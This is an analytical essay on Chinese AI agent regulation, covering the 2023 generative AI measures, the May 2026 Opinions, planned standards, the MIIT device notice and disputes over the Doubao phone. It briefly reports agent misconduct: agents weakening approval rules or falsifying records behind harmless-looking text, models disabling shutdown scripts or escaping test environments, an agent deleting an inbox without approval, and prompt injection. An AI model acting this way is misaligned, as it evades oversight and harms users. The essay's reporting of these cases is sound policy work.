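# Does China need dedicated rules for AI agents beyond its generative AI measures?

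## What the 2023 generative AI measures cover and where agents fall outside them

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Measures), in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services that respond to users with text, pictures, sound or video, such as chatbots and image generators. An AI agent (智能体) also perceives, remembers, decides, interacts and carries out tasks with some autonomy, usually because its developer has connected a language model to software that can open web pages, edit files, tap through apps or send payments.

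Ask a chatbot about milk tea and it will describe some. In February 2026 users of the Chinese assistant Qwen could tell it to order the drink, and so many did that its servers briefly crashed, as 马 (2026), in *“端侧智能体”将走向何方*, reported. (In Chinese consumer apps the word 智能体 also names chatbot characters that users make themselves. Most of those only talk.)

Whether agents need rules of their own depends partly on how much of this the existing rules already reach.

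### Who makes the rules, and how far each kind binds

China has no single AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online services, leads on most AI rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for telecoms and devices, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) for economic planning, and other bodies for consumer protection, policing, health and finance. Six departments joined the CAC in issuing the 2023 Measures, according to the order that opens the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

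These bodies issue documents of very different force. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), a lawyers' overview, sorts them into laws, administrative measures and technical standards. A finer ranking looks like this:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, Personal Information Protection Law, Civil Code |
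| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below a law | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
| Departmental rule | CAC, ministries | Binding, with little power to create new penalties | The 2023 Measures |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards body | Binding in the area it covers | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards body | Not enforceable alone, but regulators use it as a benchmark | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
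| Practice guide | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance | 2025 guide on generative AI emergencies |
| Policy opinion | CAC, ministries | Directs officials, carries no penalties | The Implementation Opinions on agents of May 2026 |

Under the Administrative Penalty Law, where no higher law provides a sanction, a departmental rule can add only warnings, public criticism and modest fines. A CAC rule on agents could therefore create new duties quickly, but it would have to rely on a law for heavy penalties.

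### What the 2023 Measures require

The Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a copy of the official questions and answers on the Measures, lists false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and bias as the problems that prompted them. AGORA's full English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has 24 articles, most of which address these problems.

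Under Article 2, the Measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide the mainland public with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption, as Cai's (2023) side-by-side comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, shows. In *平衡与发展*, the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) attribute the change to public comments. They thought it would be a relief to labs still developing models and to companies that wanted a model for their own office work.

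**Responsibility (Articles 9 and 11).** The provider is responsible as a producer of online information content. If the service involves personal data, the provider is also a "personal information handler", Chinese privacy law's term for whoever decides how and why to process such data. It must not collect personal data it does not need or illegally share what users type.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must respond with measures such as warning the user, limiting functions or suspending the service, and must keep records.

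Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The draft measures would have required both for every generative AI product before its public launch.

Under Article 21, regulators punish violations according to the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and other statutes. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, criticise publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The final measures dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

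Under Article 22, a provider is anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide a generative AI service, including through a programming interface (API) that other companies' software calls.

An agent that runs on a language model and serves the public fits these definitions. It generates text at every step, including the instructions it sends to its tools, and Article 22 has no exception for systems that also act. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) similarly concludes that Chinese law already regulates agents insofar as they are generative AI or recommendation systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that the Chinese regime reaches agents "not at all" and their actions only through the provider's liability for the service. The two disagree less than it seems, because the Measures apply to the company that runs the agent but contain almost nothing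 on what the agent may do.

### One flight, step by step

Suppose a phone maker ships an assistant that runs on another firm's language model, and a user tells it to book and pay for a flight. The phone maker offers a generative AI service to the public, so Articles 2 and 22 apply to it. The firm that supplies the model through an API is arguably a provider too.

When the agent reads the screen, it may see private messages, a bank balance, or the names of people who have not consented. Article 11 of the measures bars the collection of unnecessary personal data, and the PIPL has the same principle with stronger penalties. Regulators already enforce it against ordinary apps. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) describes a Beijing company whose app uploaded records of what users installed and deleted when they weren't using any of its functions. The app also demanded unnecessary storage access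 when users uploaded AI avatars. The regulator warned and fined the company under the Cybersecurity Law and the PIPL. A screen-reading agent that collected too much would face the same treatment, so general law covers this step.

Next the agent gives the user's name and identity number to a travel company. Article 23 of the PIPL covers this step, generally requiring a handler that passes personal data to another handler to tell the person who will receive it and why, and to obtain separate consent. It is less clear whether "book me a flight" amounts to consent for every company the agent then picks.

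To make the booking, the agent taps through the travel company's app as if it were the user. The only duties in the Measures that apply here are the general ones in Article 4, to compete fairly and respect the rights of others. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to guard against unauthorised access (Chinese text in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)*, 2025). Neither provision specifies whether access is unauthorised when the account holder asked for it but the app's owner did not.

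Suppose an agent buys an airline ticket for the wrong day. Article 14 of the 2023 measures does not apply, because the ticket is not illegal content. Article 4 requires effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. A regulator could stretch that to cover a mistaken booking, but it gives the user no refund, so the user has to turn to private law. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract that someone concludes through an automated system binds that person, so the airline can probably keep the money unless its fare rules or a court allow cancellation. Article 147 of the Civil Code lets a court rescind a deal based on a serious misunderstanding, but nobody yet knows how readily a court would treat an agent's error as the user's misunderstanding.

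The user could instead bring a claim against the phone maker, either under the service agreement that Article 9 requires or for negligence under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. According to Legal 500, the Hangzhou Internet Court held in China's first case on AI "hallucination" (confident false output) that generative AI is a service, not a product, and that liability depends on fault. Unless the contract promises more, the user would have to show that the phone maker failed to take reasonable care, which is a lot of work for a claim over one plane ticket.

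### Five possible gaps

**In-house and self-installed agents.** The Article 2 exemption made sense for chatbots, because the harm from an internal chatbot's bad answer mostly stays inside the company until a person acts on it. An internal agent can email customers or pay suppliers directly, and the Measures still do not apply. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law partly fills this gap by requiring companies that run networks to protect them and keep network logs for at least six months, whoever their software serves.

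The measures are harder to apply to agents that people install themselves. With an open-source program such as OpenClaw, which spread quickly in China in early 2026, the developer publishes code and may provide no service. The company behind the model is still a provider if it serves the mainland public, but it does not control what the program can access or change on the user's computer. The PIPL does not help much either, and the gap is widest for private users, because Article 72 exempts individuals who handle personal data for personal or household affairs.

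An agent can do harm through its actions even when its text looks harmless, and a content filter would pass that text. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boiling the Frog*, a safety test for office agents, that a model can produce a harmless-sounding message while it weakens an approval rule or falsifies a training record.

Article 14 has a related weakness, which the legal scholar Perez (2026) examines in *The Law of Stop*. Stopping a model's output does not recall instructions it has already issued, and no stop can undo a payment or an order that has gone through. Perez counts the Measures among only seven of forty AI governance instruments worldwide with a binding requirement to stop something. That requirement applies to content or a service, though, not to a system in the middle of a task. Civil liability can compensate for the damage later, but no article of the Measures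 requires an agent to ask before it pays or to make its actions reversible. Of the five gaps, this one has the firmest support in the text.

The Measures regulate the relationship between a provider and its users. A phone agent also involves the company whose app it operates, and the Measures don't settle whether the agent needs that company's consent as well as the user's permission. The company may object on grounds of security or lost advertising, citing its terms of service and unfair competition law. The phone maker can reply that the account belongs to the user, who may use any tool to reach it. Both sides have respectable arguments under general law. Courts could settle the question case by case, but until they do it remains open, and it has already led to a dispute over a phone agent's operation of other companies' apps.

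A model maker, an agent developer, a tool provider, the business that deploys the agent and the user may each contribute to one bad outcome. Article 22 lists only two roles, "providers" and "users", and a payment tool that generates no content fits neither. China's earlier rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media divide the roles more finely. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that those rules separate service providers from technical supporters and give duties to both.

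Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, people who separately cause the same harm each pay according to their share, or equally if nobody can determine the shares. The difficulty is proving those shares. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) warns that agents which delegate to other agents fragment accountability, and *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* (李 and 陈, 2025) raises the same concern about robots. Network logs may show that a payment request was sent but not which component decided to send it. The larger gap is therefore the lack of any duty to keep the records needed to apply the liability rules.

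Article 17 requires an assessment only for services that can influence public opinion. That could include a poetry chatbot with a large audience, but not a payroll agent with access to a company's bank account. Yet Huanqiu's May 2026 commentary *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* attributes the danger of agents to their high privileges, which make a wrong transaction worse than a wrong answer.

In practice, the filing trigger covers more services than its wording suggests. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on phones had completed filing (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026). But the assessment has the same focus as the trigger. The standard behind it, GB/T 45654-2025, has 31 risk categories spanning content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama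 and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Chinese safety rules mainly target content and security harms. A phone agent can therefore complete its filing without anyone testing how it handles money.

Regulators have used different triggers in other rules. Ethics review rules in force since March 2026 require outside experts to examine highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The 2026 measures on AI companions require a safety assessment once a service passes a threshold such as a million registered users. The ethics rules might cover a hospital agent, but neither set of rules would cover an agent that books flights.

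### The case that general law is enough

There are good arguments for the present rules. The Cybersecurity Law, the PIPL and the Civil Code apply whether software writes or acts, so they cover agents without amendment. They also carry substantial penalties, with fines of up to 10 million yuan under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026 (Mondaq, *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*, 2025). The amendment's new Article 20 commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and security supervision of AI, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

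General law has been enough for the courts so far. In the Hangzhou case, the judges expected a provider to take reasonable technical measures, set up ways to correct errors and tell users about the system's limits. In a defamation case over an AI search tool, the court did not accept the AI's autonomy as a defense for the platform. Courts could easily extend this reasoning to hold that a careful provider makes its agent ask before it spends money. If regulators want something more specific, they could issue rules or guidelines for agents without a new statute, because Article 16 of the Measures already requires them to write these by type and grade of service.

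This argument is strongest on personal data, where the duties are clear and regulators already fine offenders. It is weaker on actions, because fault liability applies only after a loss, and few people will sue over one as small as a plane ticket. Until enough people sue, developers cannot know which safeguards a court will consider reasonable. The argument does not apply to the assessment trigger, since no lawsuit can make a regulator test an agent before launch. Legal 500 is more critical, calling the scattered rules "ill-equipped" for risks such as a user's loss of control.

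The legal texts establish which duties apply to which conduct, but not how often agents buy the wrong ticket or whether customer demand already leads phone makers to ask for confirmation before payment. If it does, some of these gaps may do very little harm.

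## What the official documents on agents require and which of them bind

Chinese agencies have written a lot about agents since spring 2026, but very little of it is law. The documents that matter most are a May policy opinion, a mandatory standard still being drafted, and a November notice on phones and other devices that ship with an agent. Of the three, only the notice can already keep a product off the market.

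### The May 2026 Opinions

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (the May 2026 Opinions). Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, has published the opening in Chinese and English. The Opinions define agents by their autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, but do not specify how much autonomy a system needs to qualify. A chatbot character that remembers its user has some of these capabilities and may or may not count as an agent. This ambiguity does little harm because the Opinions are a policy paper, but a binding rule would need a more precise definition.

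Much of the document is industrial policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that it covers 19 application scenarios, from scientific research to social governance. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official cites the State Council's target of an adoption rate above 70 percent for agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027. The official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the risks.

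The security chapter runs from item 5 to item 14 in the full translation, Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). Item 6 is the part that deals most directly with action. It sorts decisions into three classes:

- decisions reserved to the user
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions the agent may make alone

Users keep the right to know which decisions the agent makes alone, and the final say over those decisions. The agent must not exceed what the user authorised.

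Item 6 does not assign any specific decision to a class. For the flight booking, the agent may presumably compare fares on its own but needs authorisation to pay, while a face scan stays with the user. But a phone maker could equally treat "book me a flight" as authorisation for every step, including payment. Geopolitechs lists similar open questions, such as whether an agent may delete files, email customers or submit government forms.

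Item 11 sets up two tiers. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide which uses are allowed and apply filing, testing and product recall measures. For "daily entertainment and office work", the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting of information, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

It's not obvious which tier a shopping or travel agent belongs in, because it doesn't do office work and isn't clearly in a sensitive sector, unless making payments counts as finance. The office tier is also odd, since an office agent may well have the authority to pay suppliers. Item 11 provides for filing, testing and recall "in accordance with" laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator who wants to recall an agent must rely on a power granted elsewhere.

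### Why the Opinions do not bind companies

The Opinions direct officials, and none of their ten security items sets a fine or a deadline. The CAC official calls the Opinions a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025. The lawyer Wang Xinrui of Shihui Partners also reads them as a supporting document for it, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level".

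Some secondary accounts nevertheless treat the Opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026, probably because they confuse the Opinions with the companion measures, which took effect on that date. The CAC and four other agencies issued the companion measures on 10 April, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reported. These measures cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction and explicitly exclude productivity assistants, so an agent that books flights gained no new duties on 15 July.

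The Opinions still matter for what officials do next. Item 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Seven weeks after the Opinions, the standards authority approved a plan for a mandatory standard that covers agents in general.

### The planned mandatory standard

The Standardization Administration of China's notice of 27 June 2026 (国家标准委 (2026)) lists 29 planned mandatory standards, the first of which is "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications" (plan 20263116-Q-252). China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre are its drafters. The CAC's party-side office is in charge of it, and TC260 is the technical committee.

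The project period is 18 months, so the work should finish around the end of 2027. No draft appears to be public yet. The notice also includes plans for an English version, the only translation on the list, presumably because the authorities want foreign readers too.

Once in force, the standard would be binding, because Article 25 of the Standardization Law prohibits anyone from selling a product or providing a service that fails a mandatory standard. Its requirements are much less certain. The fullest account is *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜欣, 2026), published in the telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报. The article lists information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and drift from the user's intent as the threats behind the project. According to the article, the drafters are to turn general red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, to provide a legal basis for supervision,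 market access and technical evaluation.

The phrase "market access" may matter most, because regulators could make the standard a condition of launch. A payment agent would then have to pass a test of its actions, whether or not it can influence public opinion. If regulators only consult the standard after an accident, it will mostly help courts decide what a careful developer should have done.

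The scope covers agent products and services for the public, so an agent that a company builds for its own accounts department seems to fall outside it, as it does under the 2023 Measures. Those Measures cover only services, so the word "products" could bring in software that people install themselves. But one word in a newspaper report is weak evidence, and a product standard would be hard to enforce against developers who only publish code.

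### The MIIT notice on devices with built-in agents

On 6 November 2026 the MIIT published a notice on network access for phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices with a pre-installed agent. A ministry notice ranks below a departmental rule, but this one works through an existing licence. The Telecommunications Regulations require a phone to have a network-access licence before it can connect to the public network, and a maker cannot sell a phone that fails the tests.

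According to *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a summary by the business news site 每经网, makers must verify during access testing that the agent works properly with the device, following the relevant standards. They must also assess the risk that the device will be used for fraud, and have its anti-fraud capability tested in advance. Once the device is licensed, they must keep it the same. If it undergoes a major change, they must report this to the MIIT and have the device retested as required.

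The fraud assessment might catch an agent that a scammer can talk into a bank transfer, but it would not catch one that buys a ticket for the wrong day. Xinhua's Chinese report, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), also lists permissions, data security, users' rights and "task execution" among the things makers must manage better. Task execution is the closest the notice comes to covering the quality of an agent's actions, and how much it requires will depend on the test standards.

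Before a maker releases a new version of the agent, it must write an upgrade plan, have experts assess the plan and seek comments. This is sensible, because an agent that passed its test may behave differently after an upgrade. It is less clear whether the procedure covers a change to a model on the company's servers, which can alter the agent without any update to the phone.

The notice also addresses the dispute over agents' use of other companies' apps, but press accounts of its terms differ. Xinhua reports that the notice will "promote" (推动) declarations by app developers on whether they agree to let agents call their apps. *智能体终端准入新规落地* (李雁争, 2026), in Shanghai Securities News, describes a stricter system in which developers authorise calls with an electronic signature and agents may not force their way into an app without that authorisation.

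The two accounts differ on what happens when a developer declares nothing. Under the stricter version, silence counts as refusal, so a phone maker needs consent from every travel company whose app its agent opens. Under Xinhua's version, terms of service and unfair competition law still decide the question. Xinhua's wording is probably closer to the official text, since the newspaper article is a looser paraphrase throughout. Under either version, a developer who declares a refusal will have a much better argument against a phone maker than it had in October.

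### The technical guidance

TC260 has produced most of the detailed advice. Its 90-page report on agent safety, which AI Safety in China summarised in spring 2026, lists 11 threats in how an agent perceives, plans, remembers and acts, with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread between systems. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's scope and autonomy, and mechanisms that let people intervene in a running system.

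The report also proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first listed is a basic security framework. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, collaboration among several agents, and the classification of applications by security level. Because these are only proposals, a company can ignore the report without breaking any rule.

In September TC260 published version 3.0 of its general framework for AI risks, under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) groups the risks of agents under four headings:

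| Risk | How it arises |
| --- | --- |
| Identity and permissions | Someone hijacks the agent's credentials or impersonates it, or the agent holds more permissions than it needs |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misreads the user's intent, strays from the task or follows a goal that an attacker planted |
| Tool use | An attacker takes over a tool, or a tool returns poisoned data that the agent then acts on |
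| Memory | The agent stores something false or malicious and relies on it later, or an attacker steals what it has stored |

These headings fit the flight example well. The agent could misread the date (planning), act on a false price from a booking tool (tool use), or reuse an old passport number (memory).

The framework also goes further on loss of control than the 2023 Measures. One of its boxes describes models that edited or disabled a shutdown script, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Its principles include keeping AI under human control at all times, and a separate appendix covers managing the risks of agents. It also distinguishes the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users, one more role than Article 22 of the Measures covers. But the framework is meant to build consensus and creates no duties.

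Two practice guides are closer to daily operations. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records that TC260 issued security guidelines for deploying and using agents on 1 July 2026, after a consultation in the spring. They are meant for organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models, so they cover the in-house systems that the 2023 Measures exempt. A draft guide on security when agents interact was open for comment from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. The AIIA, the industry alliance close to CAICT, has a guide on OpenClaw-type agents, but as an industry document it cannot bind the people who install them.

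The organisation that runs an agent is mostly the one that checks whether it follows the guidance. Item 12 of the May 2026 Opinions encourages third-party testing and certification, with mutual recognition of results so that companies need not repeat the same test. Item 14 adds voluntary credit ratings for developers and platforms. A large customer could insist on a certificate before buying, but no regulator has to see one unless another rule requires the test, as the MIIT notice does for devices.

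### Identity codes, pacts and plans

The MIIT notice also gives some weight to GB/Z 185-2026, the national series on agent interconnection, which would otherwise be optional. Agents on the devices the notice covers should carry a unique identity code by reference to the series. "GB/Z" marks a guidance document, which is weaker than even a recommended standard. The series sets out how agents identify themselves, describe what they can do, find each other and call tools (祝嫣然, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地*).

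李雁争 writes that the code will make an agent's behaviour traceable and settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. The claim about traceability is plausible, but the one about responsibility is too optimistic because the code identifies only the agent, not the component that caused the error.

The assessment trigger may change through a different route, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's national informatization plan for 2026 to 2030. *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (赵精武, 2026) quotes a line from the plan on improving assessment and filing for agents, on-device models and human-like interactive services. The CAC would still have to write the rule.

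| Document | Issuer and date | Force | Gap it touches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent interconnection series, GB/Z 185-2026 | National standards body, mid-2026 | Guidance; the MIIT notice refers to it for identity codes | Responsibility among several companies |
| Guidelines on agent interaction security | Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, December 2025 | Industry guidance | Other companies' apps |
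| Data-protection pact | Industry, July 2026 | Voluntary | None directly; binding law already covers personal data |
| Self-discipline convention | Industry, November 2026 | Voluntary | None that a regulator can enforce |
| Draft revision of the Internet Information Services measures | Draft of a State Council regulation, July 2026 | None until adopted; would then rank above a CAC rule | Depends on the final text |
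| Informatization plan for 2026 to 2030 | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, late 2026 | Directs officials | Assessment trigger |

The interaction guidelines in the table date from the week when WeChat and some banking apps blocked a new phone agent, an episode that Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* covers. The draft revision deserves particular attention because a State Council regulation can create heavier penalties than a CAC rule.

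### Which gaps are closed

Binding documents have not fully closed any of the five gaps. They have made the most progress on agents' use of other companies' apps, where the MIIT notice gives app developers a formal way to refuse agents access, but only for agents on phones and similar devices. The notice also requires some testing regardless of an agent's influence on public opinion, which narrows the assessment gap for phone agents but not for a payroll agent that runs in a browser.

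There is plenty of advice on harmful actions by agents, but no binding rule specific to them. Item 6 of the Opinions takes a sound approach to authorisation, and TC260 has described in some detail how agents go wrong, but a company that lets its agent pay without asking violates neither. The mandatory standard could change this from about the end of 2027.

How responsibility is divided among several companies remains unsettled. Identity codes will help to find the agent, but none of these documents imposes a general duty to record which component made which decision.

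Only advice covers in-house and self-installed agents. A company can follow TC260's deployment guidelines for its internal agents, and a private user who runs OpenClaw on a laptop can consult the AIIA guide, but the access test for phones applies to neither. The planned standard is limited to public-facing agents, which suggests that in-house systems, at least, will continue to be covered only by advice.

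## What incidents, product changes and safety tests show

### OpenClaw and the security warnings

OpenClaw, a self-installed AI agent, was suddenly so popular in China in March 2026 that people queued to get it onto their laptops, as Gordon reported in *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026). Several local governments were already offering money for similar projects when the national computer emergency response centre warned on 10 March that attackers could take full control of the program. The centre blamed its high system permissions and weak default settings. It also cited existing cases of operating errors, malicious plug-ins and prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden commands, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026).

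That same week, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security added that many installations were open to the public internet, as Zhao reported in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (2026).

Neither report describes a victim or a loss, so they are better evidence of exposure than of damage. Bisconti and colleagues describe a more specific incident outside China, in which an AI security researcher at Meta reported that an OpenClaw agent deleted her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval. A rule that agents must respect the user's authorisation, like item 6 of the May 2026 Opinions, would not have saved her emails by itself. She needed software that blocked the agent from deleting anything until she approved.

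Within days, the authorities issued advice and instructions to the state's own offices, neither of which needed a new law. Beijing warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, which cites Bloomberg. heise's *AI bot hype in China* adds that the warning extended to banks and that staff who used the program at work had to report it.

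It did much less for private users, who could ignore the advice. A binding rule on safe default settings might have helped them, but Chinese regulators could enforce it far more easily against a domestic company that packages or hosts OpenClaw than against the Austrian programmer who developed the software.

### The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

The dispute over phone agents began in December 2025, when TikTok's owner ByteDance and the phone manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153. ByteDance's Doubao assistant is built into the phone's operating system and holds a permission called INJECT_EVENTS. Sacks explains in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (2026) that this lets the assistant read the screen and tap buttons in a way that apps cannot distinguish from a human user. Li, Lv and Zheng report in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (2025) that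 by 4 December WeChat was logging people out when they used the assistant to operate the app. Taobao and Alipay also blocked the assistant.

The banks had a serious security argument, because an app that cannot tell its customer from an agent will also struggle to spot fraud. But Tencent, which owns WeChat, was probably acting partly to protect its traffic. It had already reported Huawei's AI features to regulators in 2017 and blocked links from rival office apps in 2020, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

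Users were more worried about privacy. Sacks describes a viral video in which one user's bank balance was visible on other devices logged into Doubao. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the phone sends screen images to the cloud during a task but that ByteDance does not store them there. Whichever account is right, the PIPL already covers the matter, so a regulator could investigate without any rule on agents.

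The same goes for assistants that work through accessibility services, which phone makers built for people with disabilities. Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, evaluated six phones with AI agents. It found that assistants switched on accessibility permissions without notifying users, and that some left the permission on after hailing a ride. The PIPL's duty to inform users applies here too. A technical standard could still help by requiring the permission to switch off when the task ends, which a laboratory can check quickly.

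*你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reported that the MIIT granted ByteDance's second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, a network licence on 1 September 2026. ByteDance changed its assistant for this phone so that it connects to apps through shared protocols where it can and taps the screen only as a fallback. ByteDance also published a protocol through which developers can declare whether they allow screen automation, and gave them 30 days to respond.

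*被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (定焦One, 2026) reports that 155 apps had refused the Doubao phone by 14 October. Of these, 114 belonged to Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and Kuaishou. Even the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi were among the 155. The travel site Ctrip was not, so the flight booking might still go through.

A rival, StepFun's STEPX Neo, works only through interfaces that app owners choose to open, not by reading the screen. Nearly a hundred companies have agreed to work with it, but they decide what it can do. Meituan, for example, opened its errand service but not food delivery.

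The market had produced a way for apps to refuse agents about three weeks before the MIIT notice promoted one. That weakens the case for a dedicated rule on this point, at least for large phone makers that need the goodwill of large app owners. A rule could still change the default for apps that haven't stated a position. ByteDance promised to leave alone apps that explicitly refuse, which suggests that it treats silence as permission. Under the stricter press account of the MIIT notice, silence counts as refusal.

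Declarations also don't settle who is liable when something goes wrong. CCTV's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) gives the example of an authorised agent that picks up a virus or leaks private data, and notes that nobody has yet defined who is responsible.

### What courts and regulators have done

App owners can also go to court. On 30 April 2026, in an unfair competition case, the Guangzhou Internet Court granted an interim injunction against the developer of an open-source agent that operated another company's platform through system-level permissions. According to *智能体第一案，判了什么* (浪潮不癫, 2026), a commentary on a technology news site, the court ordered the defendant to stop offering downloads, stop getting around the platform's technical protections, and delete tutorials and related data. MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) describes a broader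 order to stop developing and operating the agent. Under the narrower version, the developer could presumably release a tool that respects the platform's protections.

The interim injunction does not settle the case, but it shows that existing law can be used against a developer who only publishes code, which is difficult under the 2023 Measures. 浪潮不癫 reports that the court rejected the defence that the software was open-source and non-profit. However, the order protects the platform, not a user whose agent deletes the wrong file.

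The same commentary drew a parallel with the United States, where Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent. 杨雪 (2026), in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令*, reported that a federal appeals court has since lifted the injunction because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. The American court applied a computer hacking statute, so a Chinese court could accept its reasoning about access and still find unfair competition.

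China's top court is also building on existing law. In September 2026 it published nine model cases on unfair competition, including some about AI-generated content and bypassing platform controls, according to MLex's *China courts clarify unfair-competition risks for AI, digital conduct*.

The Hangzhou "hallucination" case involved a chatbot, but it could also matter for AI agents. The chatbot had promised the user 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise did not express the provider's intent, and that AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as an agent or representative. Neither side appealed.

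Suppose an airline's AI customer service agent promises a refund for the wrong ticket. The airline might cite the Hangzhou ruling to avoid paying. I expect the passenger's lawyer would reply that the airline deployed its agent to handle refunds, while the chatbot's provider in the Hangzhou case had never offered to pay anyone. Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law supports that reply. But this is a prediction, since the Hangzhou court did not consider such a dispute.

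Regulators have also used their existing powers against automated conduct. In spring 2026 the CAC launched a campaign whose targets included AI that runs social media accounts and poses as real users, according to EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026). Merits & Tree list the first results of what is probably the same campaign: action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Agents do run accounts in bulk, but the harm comes from what the accounts post, so content rules fit it well. The product total also does not separate agents from other AI products.

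### The chatbot characters that disappeared in July

The companion measures offer a rare chance to see how companies react to a dedicated binding rule. They cover only humanlike services with sustained emotional interaction, and normally exclude customer service bots, workplace assistants, and tools for education or research.

Providers must intervene when a user is in serious danger, such as when they express suicidal thoughts, and offer modes for different age groups. According to AI Safety in China, children under 14 need a parent's consent, and nobody may offer minors a virtual partner or family member. The final text is softer than the draft, which would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations.

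Less than two weeks before the measures took effect, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen told users they were withdrawing their "agents". *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes these as customised chatbots with a fixed persona and tone, such as a tutor, a role-playing character or a companion. Users had made many of them, and they had little in common with software that carries out tasks such as booking flights.

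Doubao set its withdrawal for 15 July, the day the measures came into force, and gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. Qwen planned to disable "humanlike interactive agents" and user-made agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July. Chen reports no reason from Qwen, but Qwen's wording closely follows the title of the measures. The measures very likely prompted both withdrawals, though neither company is on record as saying so.

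Qwen's users lost access to their old conversations, and some of the tutors and named assistants that disappeared would probably have qualified for the exclusions. Checking a huge pool of user-made characters one by one costs much more than removing the whole feature. A rule for agents that take actions could have the same effect on small developers' tools if its boundary were equally unclear.

This should not be generalized much further, because custom characters were a side feature of both apps, while ByteDance has built two phones around an agent that can shop and book. Seven weeks after ByteDance shut down its characters, the second phone had completed model filing and network licensing. Companies seem willing to accept the burden of regulation when a product matters enough to them.

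### What the safety tests measured

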